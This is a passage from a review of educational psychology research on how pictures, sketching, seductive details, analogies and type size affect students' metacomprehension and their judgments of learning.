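*Benefits from Sketching When Learning From Geoscience Texts* (Wiley, Griffin and George, 2020) reports on 180 college students who read six geoscience excerpts, with or without sketching. All, half or none of the excerpts were illustrated. The design and materials match those of the 2025 experiment with 188 students, so the two reports probably describe largely the same data and shouldn't count as independent evidence, but only the 2020 report includes relative accuracy.

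Among students who only read, relative accuracy was especially poor when half of the excerpts had illustrations. Test scores were also lowest in that condition. The poor accuracy resembles the last row of the four-text example, in which pictures added 2 points to the judgments of texts A and B and lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.45. But in the 2025 data, students did not on average predict higher scores for the illustrated excerpts, so it is unclear how pictures could have disturbed the order of their judgments.

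They could have done so by reassuring some readers and discouraging others. Suppose a complicated illustration makes a reader feel lost and lower their judgment of that text by 2 points. If the illustrations accompany texts C and D, which this reader understood best, the judgments change from 5, 6, 7, 8 to 5, 6, 5, 6. The correlation is again 0.45. Over all six ways of choosing two texts to illustrate, the correlation averages 0.73 whether the reader adds or subtracts 2 points. In a group with equal numbers of reassured and discouraged readers, average judgments would not change, but readers would on average be worse at choosing what to reread.

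Wiley and colleagues likewise suggested in 2025 that an illustration can affect different readers' opinions in different ways. The scattered judgments in Study 2 fit this idea, but nobody has shown it directly. That would take an experiment that compares the same reader's judgments of the same kind of text with and without illustrations.

The illustrations may also have made it harder for students to judge which texts they understood partly by changing how much they learned. If students put more or less effort into the illustrated texts, their scores would change as well as their judgments. The example above assumes that scores stay the same.

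### Sketching as a remedy

Sketching removed the problem in the geoscience experiment. Wiley and colleagues told students to draw the important concepts of each process as they read, and said that boxes and arrows were enough. The students who sketched had better relative accuracy overall and higher test scores, and the number of illustrated excerpts no longer mattered. The 2025 figures show that sketching did not reduce their average overconfidence. It helped them rank the texts by how well they had understood them, which is enough for choosing what to reread but not for deciding whether to stop studying.

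Like explaining, sketching makes readers produce something, but they may not need to draw the visuals themselves. Fiorella and Jaeger (2023), in *Are there metacognitive benefits of learner‐ and instructor‐generated visualizations?*, gave 133 undergraduates five biology texts in one of four ways: alone, with finished visuals, with instructions to draw their own, or with animations of an instructor's visuals. The drawing and animation groups had higher relative accuracy than the other two. The effect was fairly small, and students who drew needed more study time.

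The animation result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from producing something. Perhaps viewers connect a diagram's parts one at a time when they watch it take shape, but only glance at a finished one. Animations did not improve absolute accuracy in Wiley's 2019 experiment, though, so animation does not always help. There is more evidence that drawing helps. *Scaffolding self-regulated learning from causal-relations texts* replicated the finding that completing diagrams improves students' relative accuracy, and found that it improves their absolute accuracy as well.

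### Decorative pictures that improved monitoring

Two experiments by Scherer et al. (2023, *Instructional Science*) had a different outcome. The researchers expected decorative pictures to help if they were related to the topic. They reasoned that a related picture keeps the ideas in the text active in memory for longer, so readers store them better and can later tell more easily what they know.

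In the first experiment, 71 students on teacher education courses read eight pages about self-control. Half the students also saw photographs of things such as a library or a runner in the mountains. In the second, 56 eighth-graders read a shorter text about population growth, half of them with pictures of things such as the Earth from space or a bunch of bananas. Both groups then decided whether statements were true or false, and whether they were sure or unsure of each answer.

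Scherer et al. calculated two measures of monitoring from these answers. The first was the share of answers on which the student was either sure and right or unsure and wrong. The second was the share of correct answers the student was sure about, minus the share of wrong answers the student was sure about. On *knowledge items*, which concerned a particular part of the text, pictures raised the first measure from 0.57 to 0.70 and the second from 0.29 to 0.44 for the eighth-graders.

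Pictures did not improve monitoring on questions that required students to connect different parts of the text, which are closer to what metacomprehension researchers mean by understanding. They also did not improve the older students' monitoring on either kind of question, although they raised those students' scores on knowledge items from 77% to 83%. Two of the eight comparisons were significant, and both used the same answers from the same 56 children. By chance, the children who were given pictures were more interested in the topic before reading, and the monitoring analyses did not correct for this. The researchers had excluded another 19 children for performing no better than chance.

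More importantly, these students rated each answer after giving it, rather than predicting how well they would do. By then they had tried to remember the relevant fact and noticed how that went, and Scherer et al. suggest that this may be why the pictures did not inflate confidence. A reader deciding whether to reread a text has to judge without that experience, so the experiments do not show that decorative pictures help with that decision. They do suggest that if a picture creates an illusion of understanding, it might disappear when the reader tries to answer questions.

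### Why the results disagree

Serra and Dunlosky also found no effect of pictures on relative accuracy in their lightning experiments, but they calculated their correlations across the paragraphs of one text. A reader's interest and knowledge would vary much less between those paragraphs than between a text on lightning and one on the kidneys, so pictures were less likely to affect some judgments more than others.

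The type of picture explains some of the remaining disagreement. Decorative pictures lowered relative accuracy in Jaeger and Wiley's work, and Wiley and colleagues consider Ackerman and Leiser's results similar. Conceptual images had less consistent effects, making no difference in Jaeger and Wiley's first experiment but lowering relative accuracy in at least two of the later studies. The later diagrams may have been worse designed. Contrary to common design advice, they always appeared at the bottom of the page instead of next to the passage they illustrated, and they summarized several points at once.

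The type of judgment explains less than it first seemed to, because pictures harmed drawing judgments in Studies 1a and 2 and test judgments in Study 3. Making several judgments about each text may have blurred the differences between judgment types, since thinking about whether one could draw a process can affect how one predicts a test score. Mixing illustrated and plain texts seems to cause problems, but only the geoscience data are relevant to this, and it can't be the whole explanation because relative accuracy also fell in studies that illustrated every text.

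Chance probably accounts for much of the rest, because a correlation across four texts is a rough measurement. If a reader's judgments had nothing to do with their scores, and both followed a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so one such reader in four would get a correlation above 0.5 by chance. The standard deviation of these chance correlations is 1/√(*n* − 1) for *n* texts, which is 0.58 for four texts and 0.45 for six. Jaeger and Fiorella reported standard deviations between 0.56 and 0.61 for Study 1a, so students' correlations varied about as much as they would by chance alone.

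Averaging over many students reduces this noise, but most of the experiments did not have many. In Study 2, the group averages would have had to differ by about 0.35 to be significant. Relative accuracy with plain text is usually about 0.27, so even if pictures had reduced it to zero, the difference might not have been significant. In Study 1a, the threshold was about 0.19, and the drops were just below it, at 0.18 for the explanation judgments and 0.16 for the test judgments.

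Some studies that found no effect may therefore have missed a real drop in relative accuracy, and some of the significant effects may be flukes or exaggerations. If pictures typically cut relative accuracy in half, from 0.27 to about 0.13, an experiment with four texts per student would need roughly 300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With six texts per student, it would need about 170 in each group. The larger group in Study 1a had 92 students.

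## Interesting details and analogies

An addition to a text can increase overestimation by raising readers' judgments of their own understanding, as the brain images did, or by lowering their test scores. Uninformative illustrations did both in the study of problem solutions by Ackerman, Leiser and Shpigelman.

Researchers who study seductive details have mostly measured only test scores. A lower score doesn't show overestimation by itself, because readers may notice that they are lost. Suppose a student would predict 7 out of 10 on the lightning test and score 6 without the story about the football player's helmet, but scores 5 with it. If she still predicts 7, her overestimation rises from 1 point to 2, but if she realizes that the story confused her and predicts 6, it stays at 1.

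### How a detail might lower the score

Harp and Mayer proposed three explanations in the 1990s. The simplest is distraction, in which readers give the helmet attention they would otherwise have given to the freezing level. The second is disruption. If the helmet story comes between the collision of droplets with ice and the separation of charge, readers may fail to connect the two steps. The third is diversion. Someone who first reads about injured golfers may think the text is about the dangers of lightning, and then try to fit the rising air and ice crystals into that topic.

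In *How seductive details do their damage*, Harp and Mayer (1998) tested these explanations by trying to remove the harm. Highlighting the key content or stating the learning objectives should help if distraction were the cause, and numbering the steps should help if it were disruption. According to Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, none of these measures significantly reduced the harm. The details did more harm at the beginning of the passage than at the end, as one would expect if they suggest the wrong theme. Harp and Mayer therefore favored this explanation, diversion.

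The argument by elimination is weaker than the result on position, since bold type may be a poor way to redirect attention. But Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details*, a summary for teachers, reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Sundararajan and Adesope found an especially large effect, −0.70, for details at the *end* of the material. That is the opposite of what Harp and Mayer's explanation predicts. The comparison is less direct than theirs, though, because the studies that put details at the end may differ from the rest in other ways.

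Later experiments also disagree. In *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023) gave 247 people an online lesson on how lightning forms. The seductive details were captioned photographs about lightning's consequences. According to Wesenberg and colleagues, asking people to treat the two topics separately did not significantly reduce the harm to learning, but signaling which material was relevant did. People who received the signals reported spending less time on the details, which statistically accounted for the benefit and supports the explanation that seductive details harm learning by distracting readers.

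Wesenberg and colleagues got a different result with 195 students and a text on how coral reefs form. The seductive details were paragraphs on the uses of coral, for example in medicine. For some students, the researchers put these paragraphs in gray boxes and explained that they covered a separate topic, which reduced the harm to transfer scores and may have removed it. Also telling students that the boxes were irrelevant to the test had no significant further effect. If the details did harm only by taking attention, telling students they could ignore them should have helped most.

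The type of detail might explain the disagreement. A paragraph about coral in medicine looks like the next step in the explanation, but a captioned photograph already looks separate from the text, so readers may gain little from being told that it is. The three explanations could also all be true, and different details may do harm in different ways.

Seductive details may affect readers with less working memory more. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time, and readers with more of it should find it easier to follow an explanation through an interruption. *Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) cites a 2006 study by Sanchez and Wiley as evidence that people with high working memory capacity are less susceptible to seductive details. *Cognitive Load and Working Memory in Multimedia Video Podcasts* (Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2026)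 found no such difference. Students watched video podcasts about lightning, and those who got seductive details recalled less than the control group (*g* = 1.03; *g* is nearly the same as Cohen's *d*) but did no worse on transfer. However, the study tested 62 students when the researchers had calculated that they needed 156, so it can't rule out a moderate influence of working memory.

### How much scores fall

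Rey's 2012 meta-analysis of 39 studies and Sundararajan and Adesope's meta-analysis of 58 both found that seductive details lower scores on average. Tislar and Steelman give the breakdown, in which negative numbers mean that students with seductive details did worse.

| Meta-analysis | Test | Students | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rey | Retention | 3,535 | −0.30 |
| Rey | Transfer | 1,634 | −0.48 |
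| Sundararajan and Adesope | Retention only | 2,147 | −0.37 |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | Retention and transfer | 4,576 | −0.41 |
| Sundararajan and Adesope | Transfer only | 798 | +0.46 (not significant) |

The positive number in the last row is probably noise, since it comes from only six results and it would be strange if seductive details helped with transfer only when researchers didn't measure retention. The average effect over all 68 results was −0.33, which would move a typical student from the middle of the group to about the 37th percentile.

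*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 conference paper, pools 177 results from 50 studies and finds a smaller average effect of −0.16, or about the 44th percentile. Comprehension suffered most, followed by recall and then transfer.

The results behind these averages vary widely. In Rey's analysis, seductive illustrations lowered retention by 0.95 and seductive text lowered it by only 0.27. Of the 39 studies, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. With 30 students in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of 0.30 only about one time in five, so many experiments would miss the effect even if it were real. But journals may have been more willing to publish studies that found the effect, in which case the averages are too high.

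### What else differs between the texts

A text with seductive details usually differs from the plain version in more than how interesting it is. In a 1989 study by Garner and colleagues that helped to start this line of research, the version with seductive details was nearly 40% longer. Students may have remembered fewer main ideas simply because they had more to read. Tislar and Steelman list several other problems:

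- Some researchers used details that were relevant to the lesson, or added details to a text that was already interesting.
- Interesting details tend to be longer, and longer sentences are harder to read. Tislar and Steelman found no study that reported the reading level of the details separately from that of the main text.
- Students often had no learning objectives, so they may have remembered a main idea but left it out because they didn't know it was important.
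- Many researchers relied on students' own estimates of their prior knowledge.

The best way to control for the length that interesting details add is to give another group equally irrelevant but boring details. When Mayer and colleagues did this in 2008, students given interesting details recalled as much as those given boring ones but did worse on transfer tests. Interest itself therefore seems to hurt performance somewhat, at least on tests that require a good mental model.

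In a study that controlled for more variables, Tislar and Steelman gave 132 undergraduates a 987-word lesson on plate tectonics. One group read only the lesson, a second read it with 458 words of boring details added, and a third read it with 464 words of interesting details. The researchers chose the details from sentences that 55 people had rated in a pilot study. The two sets differed in interest but were about equally unimportant and equally hard to read. Half of each group also received a list of learning objectives. The analysis excluded 22 students who had studied the subject before.

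Overall, the type of detail had no significant effect on either test, but interesting details lowered scores among students who had the objectives. On the ten-question test of the main content, these students averaged 8.8 with interesting details, 9.6 with boring ones and 9.4 with none. On the five-point transfer test, they averaged 3.4, 4.1 and 4.1. The difference between interesting and boring details just missed significance on the transfer test. Students without objectives showed no such pattern.

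The researchers had predicted the reverse, since a list of objectives should help readers recognize what they can ignore. They suspected that students were struggling to keep the objectives in mind along with everything else, but students whose texts had interesting details did not report more mental effort. The pattern could be chance, since each of the six groups had only about 20 students and scores on the main test were close to the maximum. The experiment is too small to show that the effect disappears when the texts are properly matched, but it gives a reason to doubt that the pooled averages measure the effect of interest alone, since they include studies that didn't match the texts.

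### Whether interesting details raise judgments

Readers tend to be more confident about what interests them. Interest was the best predictor of judgments in Wiley's 2019 experiment with photographs and animations. Bauernschmidt's *Interest and metacognition* cites earlier work in which students expected to recall more from interesting texts. These are correlations, though, and students may be right to expect more from a topic they care about. Seductive details are a concern because they create interest with material that won't be on the test.

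Two experiments come closer to showing that useless additions raise judgments. In one by Lenzner, Schnotz and Müller, decorative pictures made a lesson on light and shadow seem easier to middle school students without affecting what they learned. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* cites the other in its literature review. People who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane were more confident that they could land one safely than people who had not, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". But neither experiment used an entertaining passage in an explanatory text, and finding a lesson easy is not the same as predicting one's score.

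Few experiments have added seductive details to a text and measured both readers' judgments of their learning and their test scores. Wang, Ardasheva and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the seductive details effect*, measured judgments of learning alongside retention and transfer in two experiments, with 88 and 93 school students. The result they emphasize is that, contrary to the usual account, students who read longer seductive passages scored better on transfer than those who read short ones or none. More recent experiments have mostly measured other feelings. Wesenberg and colleagues (2025) and Davis and colleagues (2026) looked at interest and mental load, but neither team set out to measure how well students thought they had understood.

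Davis and colleagues interviewed some of their students afterward, and those whose podcasts contained additional details said they felt overwhelmed. Students who feel overwhelmed may well rate their understanding lower. If that is common, seductive details could lower scores without making students more overconfident.

The claim that seductive details cause overestimation therefore rests largely on combining separate findings. If details lowered scores without changing readers' estimates of their scores, overestimation would rise by as much as scores fell. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be about 7 points for an effect of −0.33 and about 3 points for an effect of −0.16. Both increases are modest next to the 14 points by which students already overestimated their scores on plain geoscience excerpts. The increase would be larger if interest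 also raised readers' estimates, and smaller if readers noticed the harm and lowered them.

Even when interest raises readers' judgments of how much they have understood, it may not stop them from rereading. Bauernschmidt points out that students may want to return to an interesting text because they enjoy it, or may skip it because they feel they already know it.

### Analogies

Like a seductive detail, an analogy brings in something familiar and often more interesting than the topic, but it is meant to help explain the topic. Students describe texts with analogies as more interesting, more enjoyable and easier to understand. Such impressions serve as heuristic cues, so an analogy might mislead readers about how well they understand a text even while improving their understanding.

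Wiley and colleagues tested this in *When Analogies Harm*. In the first experiment, 83 college students read five science texts of about 550 words. Half got versions with about 188 extra words of analogies, such as comparing the eye to a camera or the circulation of blood to a city's plumbing. After each text, the students predicted how many of five questions they would get right. At the end, they explained what they based their predictions on. The researchers separated students who mentioned representation-based cues, such as trying to explain the main ideas, from those who mentioned only superficial ones, such as interest or memory for the text.

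For the second experiment, with 98 students, the researchers dropped the analogy that hadn't helped in the first, which compared an atom to the solar system, and spread the others through the text instead of putting them at the start. In the text on weather, a comparison to a balloon letting out air now followed the explanation of how air moves from high to low pressure. This time the analogies raised test scores, from about 2.2 to 2.6 out of 5.

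Analogies didn't significantly change the average prediction in either experiment, so they did not make students more overconfident overall. They did affect relative accuracy, but only for some students:

| Average relative accuracy | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, superficial cues | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| Experiment 1, representation-based cues | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, superficial cues | 0.19 | −0.12 |
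| Experiment 2, representation-based cues | 0.21 | 0.35 |

When the texts included analogies, students who relied on superficial cues to judge their understanding (over 60% of the students) tended to do worse on the texts they thought they had understood better. They would have been slightly better off choosing what to reread at random than following their own judgment.

Wiley and colleagues explain this by differences in how familiar readers are with each analogy. One text compares global warming to a parked car in the sun, and another compares the eye to a camera. A reader who knows how hot a parked car gets but has never thought about how a camera works may feel confident about the climate and unsure about the eye. These differences cancel out in the average prediction but disrupt the order in which the reader ranks the texts. A general belief that analogies help would instead have raised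 all the predictions, as the multimedia heuristic is supposed to do for texts with pictures.

Students in the first two experiments chose their own cues, as in the 2010 study by Thiede and colleagues. In a third experiment, the researchers gave 100 students texts with analogies and randomly assigned them to one of two instructions. They told one group to consider whether they could explain the process or answer questions about how and why it happens, and this group's relative accuracy averaged 0.34. They told the other group to consider things like how interesting or easy to read the text was, and its relative accuracy averaged 0.06. That is good evidence that the instruction matters, although the difference was not significant when the researchers measured accuracy with gamma. But all the texts in this experiment had analogies, and the instruction might have helped just as much with texts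 that had none.

Textbook analogies are often much shorter than the ones in these experiments. *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, a conference poster by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, found that geoscience textbooks often use analogies but explain them only briefly. One textbook compares the way continental glaciers spread outward from their thickest point to honey poured onto a plate, but doesn't explain the comparison further.

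Nearly every reader has seen honey spread, so the sentence is easy to agree with, even for those who don't know why honey spreads. The researchers wrote an elaborated version that explains why. The honey lands in a narrow stream but is too weak to stand up as a column, so it flows sideways and forms a wide, thin layer. A reader can apply the same reasoning to ice by asking why a thick pile of it wouldn't stay where it is, and will find a gap in their understanding if they can't answer.

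Wiley and colleagues tested simple analogies and elaborated analogies with images on undergraduates who had never taken a geoscience course. The students read textbook excerpts of about 1,000 words on six topics, including glaciers, groundwater and earthquakes, and predicted their scores on five questions about each. Simple analogies raised their predictions but not their understanding. Elaborated analogies improved both their understanding and their ability to tell which topics they had understood.

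Simple analogies produced general overconfidence, which the longer ones in *When Analogies Harm* did not. This is possibly because readers have to work through a longer analogy and may get stuck, while a one-sentence comparison gives them only a feeling of recognition. The two projects also used different texts, and the poster reports no sample sizes, so it is too early to rely much on this difference.

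Some readers don't need the help. In the geoscience experiments, students who did better on a paper-folding test of spatial skill understood the texts better and judged their understanding more accurately, whichever version they read. Jaeger, Taylor and Wiley found in an earlier study that an analogy spread through a text on El Niño helped students with weak spatial skills, but students with strong skills understood the text better without it.

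## Ease of processing or belief in pictures as the cause

A brief comparison with honey may raise readers' judgments of their understanding by giving them a feeling of recognition, and a photograph could do the same. Someone who sees a photo of a rainbow easily thinks of rain, sunlight and bands of color, and may take that ease as a sign of knowing how rainbows form. The mistake is natural because people do recall things more easily when they have come across them often or recently. Psychologists call the felt ease of taking in information or recalling it *processing fluency*. On the *fluency account*, pictures raise judgments of understanding because they create this ease.

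According to the *belief account*, or multimedia heuristic, readers judge that they have learned more because they think pictures help, whether or not the material felt easier to process. Dunlosky and colleagues call this the multimedia-superiority hypothesis.

The two accounts differ most clearly over pictures that have nothing to do with the topic. On the fluency account, people who see a photo of a chair should rate their knowledge of rainbows lower than people who see no photo, because the chair should make it harder to think about rainbows. On the belief account, any picture that seems instructive should raise judgments, but a chair doesn't seem instructive, so it should make little difference. The belief account also implies that people will expect more from illustrated material before they see it, and that changing their beliefs about pictures will change their judgments.

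Both accounts could be true at once, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other.

### A photo shown for one second

In *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes*, Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues (2017) showed people 90 phrases, such as "How rainbows form" and "How helicopters fly", with no text to learn from. Before each phrase, participants saw either a related photo or a gray box for one second. The photos showed the thing in question but not the process behind it. In three experiments, participants then rated their knowledge of the process from 1 (nothing) to 6 (everything). In two others, they answered yes or no when asked whether they understood it.

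The researchers set up the task to favor feelings of ease. Only a third of the images were photos, because ease tends to have the largest effects when most items are harder. They also told most participants that they would not have to explain anything, since people who expect to explain may think more analytically.

Across these five experiments, with 667 participants, photos raised people's estimates of their own knowledge by *d* = 0.27 (95% CI 0.21 to 0.34). The average rating rose by 0.17 points on the six-point scale, and the share of "yes" answers rose by 7 percentage points. Estimates rose slightly for most of the processes, so a few unusually helpful photos can't explain the result.

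People also answered faster after a photo, by about 0.3 seconds in one experiment and 0.15 seconds in another. A typical answer took nearly six seconds. Cardwell and colleagues take this as a sign that the photos made the processes easier to think about. But people can also tell from a photo of a rainbow what the next phrase will be about, which would save them time even if they never judged their knowledge by how easy the thinking felt.

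A more basic objection is that some photos may have taught people something or reminded them of something they knew. The researchers therefore removed every photo that either of two team members thought might help. They showed the remaining photos to 100 new people, who typed explanations of how the processes worked. An assistant who did not know which explanations had come with photos rated their depth from 1 to 7. After the researchers excluded 15 people who had looked up answers, the photos made a difference of only 0.02 points.

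In Experiment 6, another 256 people rated their knowledge of 36 of these processes. Photos still raised the ratings, but by only 0.11 points on the six-point scale (*d* = 0.12), compared with 0.16 to 0.19 points in the earlier experiments that used this scale. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but part of the original effect may have come from photos that really helped.

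The assistant rated the depth of the explanations, not their accuracy, and one group of people wrote the explanations while another rated their own knowledge. So the experiment doesn't measure how much any one person overestimated what they knew. It does show that photos can raise people's opinion of their knowledge when there is no sign that the photos improve the explanations people can give.

The belief account does not easily explain this result, because a belief that pictures help people learn has no obvious bearing on how much someone already knew about helicopters. Cardwell and colleagues still don't rule it out, because people who associate photos with gaining knowledge might claim more knowledge whenever they see one. An unrelated photo would have been a better test, but the researchers left that for future work.

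They also suggest a third explanation, that photos hide how complicated a process is. A photo of a rainbow shows the result and none of the steps that lead to it. Someone who has just seen it may think of rainbow formation as one simple event, and earlier research has found that people are more confident that they understand things they picture in a simplified way. If this explanation is right, a picture that shows the complexity, such as a cutaway of a helicopter's gearbox, should raise judgments less than a photo of a helicopter in flight, or even lower them. This might partly explain why the complicated geoscience illustrations in the 2025 experiment by Wiley and colleagues did not raise students' predictions. Ease of processing could also make people stop at the simple version, so this explanation is hard to separate from the fluency account.

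### Photos and whether people believe a claim

Researchers have also tested how unrelated photos affect whether people judge a claim to be true. Believing a claim is different from understanding it, since people can accept that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches without knowing why botanists would group them together. The experiments are still useful because they show how a photo can affect people's judgments when it carries no relevant information.

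*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) built on experiments the group published in 2012, in which people quickly judged whether claims about celebrities were true. When people didn't know a celebrity well, a photo of that celebrity at work made them more likely to accept the claim that the celebrity was alive. The same photos made other participants more likely to accept the claim that the celebrity was dead. Short verbal descriptions of the photos had a similar effect, which a special trust in pictures would not easily explain.

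The 2015 experiments used difficult trivia claims and added unrelated photos. The claim about macadamia nuts, for example, appeared with a photo of the nuts, a photo of a trash can, or no photo. The results depended on which combination each person saw. The numbers below show, in standard deviations, how much more readily people answered "true" with photos than without them.

| What each person saw | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
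|---|---|---|
| Some claims with related photos, some with unrelated photos, some with none (Experiments 1–3) | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Some claims with one kind of photo, some with none (Experiments 5–6) | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Every claim with the same kind of photo, or every claim with none (Experiments 7–8) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |

Unrelated photos made people less willing to accept a claim in the middle row, as the fluency account predicts, but made no difference in the top row. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who had seen some related photos also looked for connections in the unrelated ones, perhaps noticing that a lizard is long and thin like a thermometer. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

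The bottom row suggests that photos affect belief only when some claims have them and others don't. People seem to notice when one claim is easier to think about than the last, and that difference disappears if every claim has a photo.

Response times in Experiment 4 support the fluency account less than those in Cardwell's experiments did. The 65 students rated how sure they were that each claim was true, and related photos raised their ratings even though they took about 0.3 seconds *longer* to answer with a photo. They may have spent that time looking at it. A photo could also make a claim feel easier to imagine without speeding up the answer, but then speed would be a poor measure of ease, and the faster answers in Cardwell's experiments would be weaker evidence for the fluency account than they seemed.

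Readers might also treat a photo as weak evidence for the claim. Photos usually record real things, and readers may assume that nobody would include one without a reason. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, separated this explanation from fluency by using comparisons, such as the claim that shrimp will have increased more in price than roses over the next three months. If readers treat a photo as evidence, a photo of either shrimp or roses should make the claim more believable.

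The fluency account instead predicts that the effect depends on which item the photo shows. Earlier research indicates that people process such a comparison in order, thinking about the subject first (shrimp) and then checking it against the other item (roses). A photo of shrimp should therefore help them get started, while a photo of roses should get in the way. A photo of the subject should also help more when people would otherwise struggle to picture it. A photo of the other item should do more harm when the subject would have been easy to picture, because people then notice the unexpected difficulty.

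About 600 people took part in each of two experiments. The table shows how often they answered "true".

| Photo | Unfamiliar goods, Experiment 1 | Unfamiliar goods, Experiment 2 | Familiar goods, Experiment 1 | Familiar goods, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | 61.5% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| None | 52.6% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Item it is compared with | 49.7% | 52.1% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

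Photos of the subject raised belief only for unfamiliar goods, and photos of the other item significantly lowered it only for familiar ones. The idea that photos serve as evidence can't on its own explain why a relevant photo would lower belief. It could if a photo also made the pictured item seem more important, and so more likely to have risen in price, but then photos of the other item should have lowered belief for unfamiliar goods too, where they had no significant effect.

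This is strong evidence for fluency, but only in one kind of judgment. Participants were guessing quickly about future prices that they had no means of knowing, so they had little besides a feeling of ease to guide them. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that people treat a photo as evidence for a claim, but not the rival explanation that matters for understanding, which is that people believe pictures help them learn.

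### Large type as a parallel case

Researchers have debated the roles of fluency and belief longer and in more detail for type size than for pictures. In experiments by Rhodes and Castel (2008), people studied single words in small (18-point) or large (48-point) type and predicted how likely they were to recall each one. They predicted better recall for the large words but recalled about as many of the small ones.

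Rhodes and Castel attributed this to fluency, arguing that large words are easier to read. When they alternated capital and small letters to make words of both sizes awkward to read, the difference in predictions disappeared. Blake and Castel (2018) review later studies in *On belief and fluency in the construction of judgments of learning*. In 2014, Mueller and colleagues showed that people are no quicker to recognize words in 48-point type than in 18-point type, so large type may not be meaningfully easier to read. They also had people make predictions before seeing each word. The predictions were still higher for large type, so ease of reading could not be the reason.

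Other results that Blake and Castel cite fit the fluency explanation better. People expect to remember clear words better than blurred ones. People who report no belief about the volume of spoken words still expect to remember the louder ones better. A short delay between seeing a word and judging it also removes the effect of type size, although a belief about large type should survive a delay.

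Blake and Castel tried changing the belief directly. They told 88 students that research had shown large words to be easier to recall. In another experiment, they told online participants, 78 of whom finished, that small words were easier. If people judge only by belief, the online participants should have predicted better recall for small words, and if people judge only by ease, the researchers' claim should have made no difference. The online participants still predicted slightly better recall for large words (49%) than for small ones (47%), but the gap was much smaller than the students' average of about 11 points.

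Neither experiment had measured people's predictions before they heard a claim about type size. Blake and Castel therefore ran a third, in which 62 people studied one list before hearing such a claim and another list afterward. Those who heard that small words were easier made higher predictions for large words on the first list, as usual, but showed no clear difference on the second.

Blake and Castel propose that ease and belief add up. For example, if ease adds 5 points to the prediction for a large word and the usual belief adds another 5, the gap is 10. If the belief is reversed, it subtracts 5 and the gap is zero. This explanation works only if the two influences are about the same size. People who judged entirely by belief but were only half persuaded by the claim about small type would produce the same result. Most participants said afterward that they had definitely believed the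 claim, but they may not have applied it to each new word.

Type size also seems to affect people's predictions of what they will remember only under certain conditions. In *Finding the limits of the metacognitive illusion*, Gonzalez, Simone and Whitfield (2025) had 100 people choose the English translation of a Swahili word from four options. They then displayed the correct answer in type larger than, smaller than or the same size as the other options, and asked people to predict whether they would remember it. Type size had no significant effect on predictions or on later memory. By then people knew whether they had chosen correctly, which was a much better guide to their chances of remembering the answer than type size was.

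### Why telling people may not be enough

If readers misjudge their understanding because of a false belief, correcting that belief seems an obvious remedy. Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026), in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, tested several ways to correct beliefs about type size. The four experiments had 434 people in their final samples. In each of three rounds, participants studied 40 new words, predicted their recall of each and took a test. Some received feedback between rounds.

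The most detailed version began with a table of every word, sorted by type size, showing the person's own prediction and whether they had recalled the word. A second table gave earlier participants' average scores, with a note that many students overestimate the effect of type size. The last part was a written explanation of how large words can seem more memorable during study and why that impression is unreliable. Earlier warnings were only instructions to ignore type size, and Navarro-Báez and colleagues thought such a warning might fail because it contradicts what people feel while studying.

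None of the feedback significantly reduced the influence of type size on predictions compared with no feedback. But in three of the experiments, that influence shrank from round to round in every group, including the one that got no feedback. The table shows the difference between predictions for words in large and small type, divided by how much that difference varied between people.

| Experiment | Other feature that varied | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
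|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the word would appear once or twice | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Whether the word would appear once or twice | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Whether the word would appear once or twice | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Normal or alternating letters | No significant change | | |

Seeing a word twice greatly helps people remember it, while alternating letters made no significant difference to recall. So type size may have less influence when people have a better cue. But Navarro-Báez and colleagues did not randomly assign people to these experiments, and Experiment 2 moved partly online during the pandemic, so something else might explain the difference between them.

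(Large type is not always useless either. In two of the four experiments people recalled large words slightly better, which makes their predictions an exaggeration of a small real effect.)

After the later rounds, over 40% of the people who got the most detailed feedback said that they had recalled large and small words equally well. That was roughly true of participants as a whole, but not of most of the people who said it. These people still predicted better recall for large words, by about as much as people who had received no feedback. The subgroups were small, but the finding resembles one from the geoscience experiment, where almost every student believed that images help them learn, yet illustrations did not raise their predictions. Apparently, people can hold a general belief without applying it to a particular item, and can keep favoring an item after giving up the belief that would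 justify it.

In the first round of each experiment, people overestimated their recall by 5 to 9 percentage points on average. By the second round, after they had taken a test, most groups' predictions were about right or slightly too low. A test can therefore correct general overconfidence even if a misleading cue still affects people's predictions.

### How far the explanations have been separated for texts

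Few of these experiments gave people anything longer than a sentence to read. *Is a picture really worth a thousand words?* is the closest test of pictures as learning material. Carpenter and Geller let people spend as long as they liked studying Swahili words paired with either a picture or an English translation. People were more confident about the words with pictures but did not study them any faster. If pictures had made learning feel easier, people might have moved on sooner, so the result somewhat favors belief as the cause. However, study time is only a rough measure of ease, and a picture that replaces a translation serves a different purpose from one printed beside an explanation.

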